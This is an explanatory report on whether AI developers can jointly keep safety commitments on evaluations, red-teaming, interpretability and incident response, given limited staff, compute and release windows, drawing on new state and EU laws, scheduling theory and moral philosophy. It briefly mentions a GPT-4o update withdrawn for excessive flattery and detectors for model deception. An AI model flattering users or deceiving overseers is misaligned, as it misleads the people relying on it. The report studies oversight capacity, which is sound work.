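# Can an AI developer keep all its safety commitments at once? Evaluations, interpretability, red-teaming and incident response under limited staff and compute

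## What have AI developers promised, and what does each promise use up?

AI developers, or AI labs, are companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have made safety commitments, which are public promises to do specified safety work, and legislators in the United States and Europe have turned some of these into legal duties. Most of the commitments look manageable individually, but they all draw on the same specialists, chips and time, and much of the work is due in the short period between a near-final model and its release.

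Most of the promised work is of four kinds. The first is evaluation, which means structured testing of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes how Anthropic checked whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic ran trials to see how much the model helped novices, tested how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark.

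Red-teaming is a search, by people or by other models, for ways to make a model or its safeguards fail. In 2022 Anthropic hired people to try to talk its language models into giving harmful answers, and studied which attacks worked. A red team can always try one more attack, so somebody has to decide when to stop, whereas an evaluation usually ends when the model has finished the tasks.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity inside one of their models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge in different conversations.

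Incident response means detecting, stopping, investigating, fixing and reporting a harmful event. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering, and then published an account of how its tests had missed the problem.

### Which promises are binding

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act bind developers today, and New York's RAISE Act will from 1 January 2027. The pledges companies have signed since 2023 are voluntary, though the new laws have given some of them legal force.

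The first pledges came in July 2023, when seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised at the White House to test their models before release, with outside experts involved, and to protect unreleased models from theft. No statute penalizes companies for breaking these promises. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish what is now called a frontier safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities require which tests and safeguards. The Seoul commitments are also voluntary. Twelve companies have published frameworks, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

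METR compared the twelve frameworks and found nine common elements. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run the model. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine say when they will test, and nine give conditions for halting a release. Eight give conditions for halting development itself. Seven promise to test in a way that draws out everything the model can do. A framework does not by itself bind the company that wrote it, because the company can change it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

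California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from AI developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The law defines "large" as having annual revenue above $500 million and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company still chooses much of what it promises, but it can now be fined for breaking those promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, so fines may be hard to impose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as one in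 which companies design their own risk management and public bodies check their claims.

New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers will have to implement, publish and follow frameworks, and developers will have to report safety incidents. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the original version allowed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted a law on the same subjects.

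Federal action could undo all three. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. A draft Senate bill would also override state AI laws and give the federal government the power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

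The AI Act is the binding law in Europe. Article 55(1) places four duties on providers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as evaluating the models, assessing and mitigating systemic (roughly, large-scale) risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026.

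The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of meeting those duties. A company that does not sign has the same duties and must show compliance by other means. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

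That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains the most detailed safety promises that developers have made to a government. It treats red-teaming as one method of evaluation and devotes a whole commitment to serious incidents. It does not include interpretability among its examples of evaluation methods, and METR's nine elements have no heading for it. If a developer is short of people, postponing interpretability research is therefore probably less likely to breach a written duty than postponing any of the other work.

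### What the work draws on

The Code is also the best public guide to what testing consumes, because one of its appendices lists what evaluation teams must have.

These commitments require specialist staff. Under the Code, signs that an evaluator is qualified include a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a published and widely used test, or three years' work in a field directly relevant to the risk. A developer that searches early and still finds no qualified outside evaluator may go ahead without one, provided it treats the missing evidence as added uncertainty. Regulators recruit the same specialists. The experts who led the drafting of the Code urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, and noted that Britain's AI Security Institute had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

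The Code also calls for enough compute, meaning processing capacity on AI chips, to allow long test runs, parallel runs, and repeat runs when a software bug spoils the first attempt. A developer could use the same chips to train its next model or to serve customers.

More calendar time is harder to get. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. It also requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. One team examining these in turn, at 20 business days each, would take sixteen weeks. Four teams working in parallel could finish in four weeks, but that would require four times as many people, and the teams would all need the chips at once.

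Evaluators also need access to the unreleased model, often including its internal activity and a version with few or no safeguards. This conflicts with the promise to keep unreleased models secure. The same Code tells developers to limit how many people can reach the weights of these models through less protected interfaces, and it warns that deeper access for evaluators can endanger security.

Someone senior then has to decide. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final call. A company can hire more evaluators, but the same few people still have to read the reports, and they may have to handle a serious incident in the same week as a release decision.

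The table sets the four kinds of work against these five resources. The entries are judgements from the nature of the work, not measurements.

| Work | Specialist staff | Compute | Calendar time | Access to the unreleased model | Senior attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Subject experts, and engineers who can draw out a model's full ability | High: long, parallel and repeated runs | Mostly the weeks before release | Yes, including a version with few safeguards | High: results feed the release decision |
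| Red-teaming | People skilled in attacking models or in the dangerous subject | Moderate; higher when models do the attacking | Before release, and again after each change to safeguards | Yes, with safeguards on and off | When a weakness forces a repair or a delay |
| Interpretability | Researchers who can analyse internal computations | Can be high | Months of research; the weeks before release only if findings inform the decision | The deepest: weights and internal activity | Low, unless a finding bears on release |
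| Incident response | Security staff, investigators, and people who know the model well | Varies: log searches and reruns | Starts without warning and runs against legal deadlines | Sometimes, when the model is in use only inside the company | High from the first day |

### Promises to spend and promises to achieve

An input commitment is a promise to spend a given amount, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute for research on controlling very capable AI. An outcome commitment is a promise to reach a given result. For example, OpenAI promises in its framework not to release a model whose capabilities it rates "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

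A manager can schedule an input commitment, and an auditor with access to the accounts can check it, but a developer can fulfil it completely and learn nothing useful. Outcome commitments are closer to what the public cares about, but nobody knows beforehand how much work they will take. Under the Code, a developer that finds a model's risks unacceptable must add safeguards and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again before it proceeds. The work required depends on how many rounds this takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each round takes four weeks and has a 50% chance of success, regardless of earlier rounds. A model then needs eight weeks on average, but one in eight will need more than twelve. A developer that plans for the average will miss its date quite often, or be tempted to accept more risk.

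Duties also differ in how long they last. The Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, which need not be repeated unless something important changes. But signatories must also run lighter tests throughout a model's life, monitor it after release, and track and report serious incidents within fixed deadlines. They must give the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, and review the framework at least once a year. They must maintain security measures until they delete or publish the model's weights.

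Each release can therefore add to the ongoing work a developer already has when the next model arrives. The Code reduces this work in several ways. A developer need not repeat assessments that still hold, and it can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed or if a more capable one will replace it on the market within a month. It can also avoid some of the work by treating a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. These provisions help a company that releases minor variants much more than one whose every release is a clear step up in capability.

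### Do the promises come with a budget?

Safety commitments hardly ever specify resources in numbers, as far as the published evidence shows. Measure 8.2 of the Code requires a company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of resources "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". It lists people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing, but gives no amount or share for any of them. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk, so the budget depends on the intended result and the amount is left open. The Code is rarely more concrete than its figure of 20 business days for an evaluation, which it gives only as an example.

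The Code requires signatories to report to the AI Office, before release, what access and other resources their evaluation teams had. The public may see only a summary, and because the duty concerns evaluation teams, the report would not show how a company divides its staff between testing, interpretability and incident response.

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the companies' twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score any company got on each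 criterion would reach 54%.

These scores are based on written promises, so they underrate companies with strong internal practice but thin documents and overrate those that write well but do little. The standard is also deliberately high, and the scoring involves judgement. SaferAI had helped write one of the frameworks, from the Emirati company G42, which came third.

The researchers marked down discretionary wording, such as xAI's change from "would" to "may" between two versions of its framework in 2025. A company under pressure can drop something it "may" do without breaking its word, so such promises don't firmly commit staff or chips. The frameworks are often vague about timing too. METR counted nine that address how often to test, but Stelling and colleagues, who were looking for a regular schedule, gave seven of the twelve companies 10% or less on this point. Naver, a South Korean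 company, did have a schedule, which called for testing every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Without a schedule like this, it is hard to estimate how many evaluators a promise will require in a year.

None of the 65 criteria covers an overall safety budget, so the study does not show whether any framework contains one. Four criteria are related. Two cover teams that search for unknown risks, one inside the company and one outside, including what resources, time and access they get and why that is enough. No company scored above 10% on either. Another covers the methods for drawing out a model's abilities, including details such as the compute used. OpenAI scored 90% and five companies scored zero, but the score is for the whole justification, so a high one does not mean that the company published a compute figure. The last requires an executive risk officer with enough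 staff. The median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, for a framework that made its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources" but gave no figure for what would be sufficient.

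## How can promises that are each achievable be impossible together?

The frameworks give almost no amounts, so an outsider cannot compare the resources a developer's promises would require with the resources it has. Yarnall, Østbye and colleagues (2009) made that comparison for family doctors in *Family Physicians as Team Leaders*. They took the US guidelines on prevention and chronic disease, added time for acute complaints, and calculated that a doctor with 2,500 patients would need 21.7 hours a day to do everything recommended. The figure depends on how much time they allowed for each task. A doctor could probably follow any one of the guidelines. The overload appears only when the times are added together, and people who write a guideline for a single disease have little reason to do that.

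AI safety commitments can go wrong in the same way. A commitment is individually feasible if the developer could keep it by devoting its whole budget to it. A set of commitments is jointly feasible if the developer can keep all of them within the same budget and deadlines. To put the budget part in symbols, let rᵢₖ be the amount of resource k (staff time, say, or compute) that commitment i needs, and let Bₖ be the amount of that resource available. Commitment i is individually feasible when

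rᵢₖ ≤ Bₖ for every resource k,

and commitments 1 to n are jointly feasible when

r₁ₖ + r₂ₖ + … + rₙₖ ≤ Bₖ for every resource k.

Any set of commitments that passes the second test also passes the first, but many sets pass only the first. These sums leave out dates and assume that no piece of work serves two commitments.

### An example with 40 specialists

All the quantities in this example are invented. A developer has 40 safety specialists for a 12-week quarter, or 480 person-weeks (a person-week is one week of one qualified employee's work). It also has 100 units of compute and has made four commitments.

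| Commitments | Person-weeks (480 available) | Compute units (100 available) | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 200 | 40 | Yes |
| Interpretability | 150 | 45 | Yes |
| Red-teaming | 140 | 20 | Yes |
| Incident response | 60 | 5 | Yes |
| Evaluations + interpretability (the largest pair) | 350 | 85 | Yes |
| Evaluations + interpretability + incident response | 410 | 90 | Yes |
| Evaluations + red-teaming + incident response | 400 | 65 | Yes |
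| Interpretability + red-teaming + incident response | 350 | 70 | Yes |
| Evaluations + interpretability + red-teaming | 490 | 105 | No |
| All four | 550 | 110 | No |

Each commitment takes less than half of the available staff time and less than half of the compute. Any two fit within the budget, as do three of the four possible combinations of three. All four together exceed it by 70 person-weeks and 10 units of compute.

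If the developer hires six more specialists, it has 552 person-weeks, which is enough for everything, but it is still 10 units of compute short. If it buys 10 units of compute instead, it is still 70 person-weeks short. Neither purchase makes any further combination possible, because the one set of three commitments that fails is also over budget on both resources. In economic terms, each resource has a shadow price of zero here, meaning that one extra unit of it achieves nothing, at least if a partly kept promise has no value. A manager who tried each purchase separately might wrongly conclude that money would not help.

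Dropping incident response, the cheapest commitment, would not rescue the plan either, whereas dropping any of the other three would. (Which one ought to give way is a separate question, since the amount of work a commitment takes is a poor guide to its importance.)

A developer can get into this position without making an obvious mistake. Harbourne, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Value Optimization in Sporadic Task Systems*, point out that removing a task from a workable set of computing tasks leaves the set workable, while adding a valuable task can make it unworkable. Likewise, a company that comfortably keeps three promises can make a fourth that would be achievable alone, and become unable to keep all four. The head of each of the four teams could truthfully tell the board that their own promise was achievable, and checking the promises two at a time would not reveal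 the problem either.

### When the quarter has room but the release window does not

Evaluations and red-teaming can fit within the quarter's totals and still need more staff time than is available just before a release. Suppose the release window, from near-final model to release, lasts three weeks, so the 40 specialists can supply 120 person-weeks. If 90 of the 200 person-weeks for evaluations and 50 of the 140 for red-teaming must fall in that window, the two together need 140 person-weeks, 20 more than are available. Over the whole quarter they need only 340 of the 480 person-weeks and 60 of the 100 compute units, but specialists' unused time from earlier weeks can't be carried into the window.

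A longer window would solve this. Four weeks (the EU Code's 20 business days) would provide 160 person-weeks. Chips are limited in the same way, since 100 units spread evenly over the quarter provide only 25 in any three weeks. But a developer can probably borrow chips from a training run for three weeks more easily than it can find a biologist who knows how to test the model.

Scheduling theory, which studies how to fit jobs into limited time on limited machines or staff, has a general condition for such cases. Take any interval from a time t₁ to a later time t₂, and add up all the work that cannot start before t₁ and must finish by t₂. Then

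work confined to the interval ≤ capacity × (t₂ − t₁), for every such interval.

*RL-TIME* (2025), a paper on scheduling in embedded computers, gives the condition for a single processor core. *The Soft Cumulative Constraint* (2009) makes the same comparison for a resource with several units, such as a team. It also counts the part of a job that must fall within the interval, even if the rest may run past the end. For example, suppose a four-week study must begin during the release window, at least a week before it closes, and cannot be interrupted. At least one week of the study then falls in the window, even if the results are due much later.

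A plan that breaks the condition is impossible, and a plan that meets it may still fail, depending on the kind of work. Harbourne and colleagues, citing a result that Sanjoy Baruah and others published in 1990, explain that meeting the condition is enough for a single processor that can pause and resume any job without overhead. *Efficient Feasibility Analysis for Real-Time Systems with EDF Scheduling* (2007) likewise describes the test as exact if one checks all intervals. The processor only has to work at all times on whichever available job is due first.

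If the processor follows this rule and misses a deadline at t₂, there was a last moment before t₂, called t₁, when it was idle or working on a job due after t₂. From t₁ to t₂ it worked without a break on jobs that arrived after t₁ and were due by t₂, and it still did not finish them. Those jobs must have needed more time than the interval contained, so the plan broke the condition.

Forty specialists behave like one fast processor only if they are interchangeable, can divide any job among any number of people, and lose nothing by switching between jobs. Safety work is not like that, so a plan can meet the condition and still fail. *Comments on "Gang EDF Schedulability Analysis"* (2017) gives an example with three processors and two jobs that each need two processors at once. One job lasts two hours, say, and the other one hour, and both are due after two hours. Together they need six processor-hours,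 which is exactly what three processors supply in two hours. But running the jobs at the same time would take four processors, and running them one after the other would take three hours. Three biosecurity experts would have the same problem if two tests each needed two of them at once.

Commitments can also conflict when work cannot be paused. Suppose a specialist has three weeks to run a two-week laboratory trial, but an incident will take up all of week two. The work fits exactly if the trial can be paused after week one and resumed in week three, but not if it has to run without a break.

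Many safety duties also recur, often at unpredictable times. Harbourne and colleagues describe a recurring task by the time it takes (C), the time allowed for it once it arises (D), and the shortest gap before it can arise again (T). In a window of length ℓ, provided ℓ is at least D, the task can demand at most

(⌊(ℓ − D) / T⌋ + 1) × C,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. A processor, or a team that does one thing at a time, can guarantee every deadline only if these demands add up to no more than ℓ for every window length.

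Here is how that works for a team with three duties, again with invented numbers.

| Duty | Time it takes the team (C) | Time allowed (D) | Shortest gap between occurrences (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate an incident | 1 week | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Evaluate a new model | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Check a minor update | 1 week | 3 weeks | 8 weeks |

Over the long run, these duties take up at most 54% of the team's time. The team can finish any two on time if they arise on the same day, but all three together would require four weeks of work within three weeks.

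The short deadlines cause the problem. If each duty were due only when it next occurred, so that D equalled T, the condition would only require a long-run load of at most 100%, and this team would pass easily. A developer can therefore rely on average workloads only where its deadlines are loose, and legal deadlines for reporting incidents are tight. Under the Code, for example, a company has two days to make a first report if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

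The condition also makes a plan easier to refute than to guarantee, because a critic needs to find only one overloaded window, while the developer has to rule out all of them. Harbourne and colleagues prove that picking the most valuable workable set of recurring tasks is, in the worst case, probably harder than the classic problem of packing the most valuable items into a knapsack. This hardly matters for a dozen duties, since a computer can try every combination.

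Nuclear regulators have faced a similar problem. *Implementation of the Cumulative Effects of Regulation Process Changes* (2012), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff paper, describes plant operators who must meet several complex requirements in a limited period with limited resources, including too few experts on a particular issue. The staff warned that this could distract people from other duties that keep plants safe. The paper defines this risk but does not show that overload has caused accidents.

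At a public meeting in May 2012, participants suggested that the Commission could delay a rule, set different timetables for different sites, or use exemptions and enforcement discretion. The staff did not think enforcement discretion was the best tool, and they insisted that safety and security came before reducing the regulatory burden. They agreed to start asking companies about demands from other agencies. An AI developer with duties in California, New York and the EU could face the same accumulation of demands, although New York reduced the risk when it brought its law closer to California's.

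### Plans that fit on average

Nobody knows in advance how much work incidents will bring. If incidents took 150 person-weeks instead of 60 in the 40-specialist example, two more triples would fail. Evaluations, interpretability and incident response would need 500 person-weeks, and evaluations, red-teaming and incident response would need 490. The only triple still achievable would be interpretability, red-teaming and incident response, at 440.

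A planner who budgets for the average could easily miss this. Suppose that in any quarter there is a 75% chance that incidents take 30 person-weeks and a 25% chance that they take 150. The average is 60, the same as in the table. A developer that has promised only evaluations, interpretability and incident response has 130 person-weeks left for incidents, more than twice the average need, but it still has a 25% chance of failing each quarter. If the quarters are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%.

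This developer has 100 person-weeks to spare in a quiet quarter and is 20 short in a bad one. The surplus doesn't cover the shortfall, because staff can't save unused time for later. The specialists could carry some of the surplus forward by using quiet weeks to build tools that make later incidents quicker to handle, but spare time in one quarter doesn't excuse missing a legal reporting deadline in the next.

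The more safety promises a developer makes, the more likely it is to break at least one. Suppose a developer gives each of four teams a budget that is enough nine times out of ten, the overruns are independent, and the teams cannot lend each other staff. All four then stay within budget only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Sharing staff helps, because one team's spare weeks can cover another's overrun. It helps less if overruns tend to coincide, and they probably do, because a model with unexpectedly strong abilities could lengthen the evaluations, give the red team more to attack and cause more incidents after release.

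Engineers who schedule computers for hard deadlines avoid the problem by planning for the longest time each job can take. Red-teaming has no such maximum, and neither does an investigation that keeps turning up new questions. A developer can realistically guarantee its promises only up to a stated size of incident, and only if it keeps enough staff time and compute in reserve. It also needs some slack for ordinary weeks, because queues grow long well before the work fills all the available time.

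### Work that serves two promises

Adding up separate estimates can also exaggerate the conflict, because teams can share some of the work. Evaluators and red-teamers both need a test harness, the software that puts a model through tasks and records what it does. Interpretability researchers might build a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception, and incident responders could use it to spot problems after release.

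Computer scientists study this situation as the set-union knapsack problem. In the version that *Coordinating Monetary Contributions in Participatory Budgeting* (2022) describes, each item consists of elements, and the same element can belong to several items. The knapsack has to carry each element only once, however many of the chosen items use it. *Iterated two-phase local search for the Set-Union Knapsack Problem* (2019) gives each element j a weight wⱼ and a variable xⱼ, which is 1 if any chosen item uses the element and 0 if none does. With m elements, the limit is then

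w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ ≤ C,

where C is now the capacity of the knapsack. A developer would need one such inequality for staff time and another for compute.

Suppose the estimates for evaluations and red-teaming in the example each include 50 person-weeks and 8 units for the same harness, and the estimates for interpretability and incident response each include 25 person-weeks and 4 units for the same detector. Counting each tool once reduces the total from 550 person-weeks and 110 units to 475 and 98, so all four commitments just fit.

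Sharing the harness also reduces what a developer gains by breaking a promise. Abandoning red-teaming would free 140 person-weeks if the teams shared nothing, but only 90 if they share the harness, because the evaluators still need it. A late harness would delay both teams, and if a bug in it hides some of the model's behaviour, both will probably miss it. Evaluations and red-teaming would then give less independent assurance than two separate promises suggest.

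Sharing work between teams saves effort only when both can use it unchanged. A harness built for scored tests may need weeks of alteration before people can improvise attacks with it. Promises can also conflict, as tight security and access for evaluators do, and keeping both then takes more than the sum of their separate estimates. As far as published evidence shows, no developer has disclosed how much of its safety work overlaps, so it is hard to tell whether the savings from shared work outweigh the extra work from conflicts.

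### Do two duties add up to a duty to do both?

The arithmetic doesn't settle what a developer owes when it can keep each of its promises but not all of them. Philosophers have long argued about such cases, mostly involving one person and two duties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a person in a moral dilemma is required to do each of two things and can do either one but not both. The dilemma is genuine only if neither duty overrides the other.

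Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, gives the example of Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport at 7pm and another at a distant gym at the same time. Two plausible principles turn her predicament into a contradiction:

1. Mary ought to go to the airport at 7pm.
2. Mary ought to go to the gym at 7pm.
3. She cannot do both.
4. Anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. (This is the agglomeration principle.)
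5. So Mary ought to do both, from 1, 2 and 4.
6. If someone ought to do something, they can do it. ("Ought implies can.")
7. So it is not true that Mary ought to do both, from 3 and 6.

Since 5 and 7 contradict each other, at least one of the assumptions that led to them must be rejected. Some philosophers reject "ought implies can". Others deny that Mary really has both duties. Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration in his 1965 essay *Ethical consistency*. He argued that a person who understands the conflict believes, in a phrase that Beirlaen quotes, "that he ought to do each of them", but not that he ought to do both.

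On this view, "ought" works like "can". A developer may be able to finish its evaluations by Friday, and able to finish its red-teaming by Friday, without being able to finish both. Williams returned to the subject in 1985. According to Fives (2024), his later argument is that "ought implies can" does not by itself rule out conflicts of duty, and that philosophers who want to rule them out must also assume agglomeration.

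Beirlaen thinks Williams went too far, because people often need to combine duties. Suppose Smith ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service, and also ought not to fight. It follows that Smith ought to perform alternative service, but the standard derivation begins by combining the two duties. Beirlaen therefore proposes that two duties combine whenever a person can fulfil both together, and otherwise remain separate.

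This repair is sensible and keeps the logic free of contradiction, but it would not settle which commitments the developer with 40 specialists should keep. Under Beirlaen's rule, the developer has a duty to carry out each of the three triples that fit. Any two of those triples together contain all four commitments, so the developer can carry out only one triple.

Another argument against dilemmas does not use agglomeration. It assumes that if someone ought to do something, they also ought to bring about whatever unavoidably results from doing it. Given the budget, a developer that does its evaluations, red-teaming and incident response will unavoidably leave its interpretability work undone. It would follow that the developer ought not to do the interpretability work, which it has also promised to do. The encyclopedia describes the principles behind this argument as harder to give up than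 the two in Mary's case. Defenders of dilemmas commonly reply that a duty to do something does not extend to everything that results from doing it. That seems right here, since promising to evaluate a model does not commit the developer to neglecting interpretability.

The developer's four commitments are consistent as a set of rules. The encyclopedia quotes a definition by the philosopher Ruth Marcus, on which rules are consistent if there is some possible world where people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The commitments meet this definition because a developer with a large enough budget could always keep them all. The conflict depends on the budget, which the documents leave out, so searching them for contradictions would turn up none.

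Many philosophers who deny that genuine moral dilemmas exist think the real duty in such cases is to do one thing or the other. If someone can save either of two drowning people but not both, few would say the rescuer does wrong by saving only one. Likewise, a developer would do no wrong if it kept any three promises that fit within its budget. But the developer, unlike the rescuer, created the conflict itself by making the promises and setting the budget. The encyclopedia distinguishes dilemmas that the world imposes from those that people bring on themselves, for instance by knowingly making two conflicting promises. Philosophers disagree about whether the second kind are genuine dilemmas. Either way, the developer still has to decide what to do now, and it can still deserve blame for having promised too much.

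What a developer can do also changes over time. It probably cannot find six more qualified specialists in the middle of a three-week release window, but it could have hired them a year earlier, and it can often still postpone the release. A lack of capacity is a good excuse only if the developer could not have foreseen the shortage and cannot move the date. A sudden wave of incidents with legal reporting deadlines might meet both conditions, but a predictable clash between evaluations and red-teaming before a planned release would not.

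Breaking a promise can leave an obligation even when the choice is justified. The encyclopedia cites the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that someone who breaks a fairly trivial promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up in some way to whoever they made the promise to. For an AI developer, that would mean at least telling the public which commitment it has put off and why.

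## How much compute and staff time do developers give to safety work?

To judge whether a developer can keep all its safety commitments at once, an outsider would need to know how much compute and staff time it has set aside for them. The best public evidence on compute is Anthropic's estimate for a single week in July 2026. OpenAI promised a share of its compute to a safety team in 2023, but people familiar with the work have said the team never received it. There are even fewer good figures for staff.

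### One week at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that AI companies measure and publish how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate their compute. Its paper, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also gives the company's own results. Anthropic chose compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. A few days before the proposal, Anthropic's chief executive had called for the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

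Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The article also gives a figure of 12%, but its meaning is less clear, so the 6% is safer to use. EconoTimes describes the 12% as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research, which would not be a measure of safety work. It could also be safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, which would be twice its share of Anthropic's research compute overall.

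The figure is a share of research compute, so it presumably leaves out the chips that serve customers and any safety checks that run alongside them. It is also a poor measure of effort. Anthropic itself pointed out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. To use invented numbers, if a fifth of a company's researchers work on safety and use 6% of its research compute, each of them uses about a quarter as much as a colleague working on something else. The percentage would be the same whether they needed no more than that or were waiting for chips.

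Safety's share of compute in a single week can also be misleading. Suppose safety work uses 6 of 100 units of research compute. If a training run that was using 40 units ends and its chips go to serving customers, safety's share rises to 10% without any increase in safety work. The share could also look very different just before a release, when evaluators are running most of their tests, than in the middle of a training run. Over longer periods, the share can fall while safety work grows. If research compute doubles and safety compute rises by half, a 6% share becomes 4.5%.

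### OpenAI's promised 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This promise was not easy to check, although commitments about inputs such as compute are supposed to be.

The promise was based on the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. The timing was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work, who said nobody had explained whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth year.

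The table shows how much this matters if a company's compute doubles every year. The growth rate and the exact split in the last row are invented.

| Promised share of July 2023 compute | Share of actual compute in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share over all four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
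| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

The company would spend about 5% of its compute over the four years on the promised work even under the most generous of the three readings, and little more than 1% under the other two.

OpenAI also left it unclear who would get the compute. It introduced the new team and the 20% together in one passage of the announcement, but in another it dedicated the compute to solving "the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute.

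OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount in the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but the sources said managers routinely turned the team down. They said Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, was the executive who told the team its requests had been refused, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

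The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their equity in the company. Five said the problem got worse after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while one said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the claim of a shortage but not any particular percentage.

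According to Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker article on Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz put the team's share of compute at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. This fits what Kahn's sources said. If the share was measured in chip-hours, it would overstate what the team received, because older chips do less work per hour.

In a summer 2024 reply to questions from US senators, OpenAI said it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety over a multi-year period. It said it had always meant this to cover safety work across the company and was still upholding the commitment. OpenAI did not say in the reply how much compute the Superalignment team had received or how much it had used for safety so far.

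Both accounts could be true. A company can refuse one team's requests and still meet a company-wide target, especially if it has until July 2027 to do so. However, "AI safety" is much broader than the superintelligence alignment in the announcement. It might even cover the monitoring OpenAI introduced in 2026, which adds about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), a figure unrelated to the company-wide target. With a definition that broad, OpenAI could keep its promise without doing much of the research it had announced.

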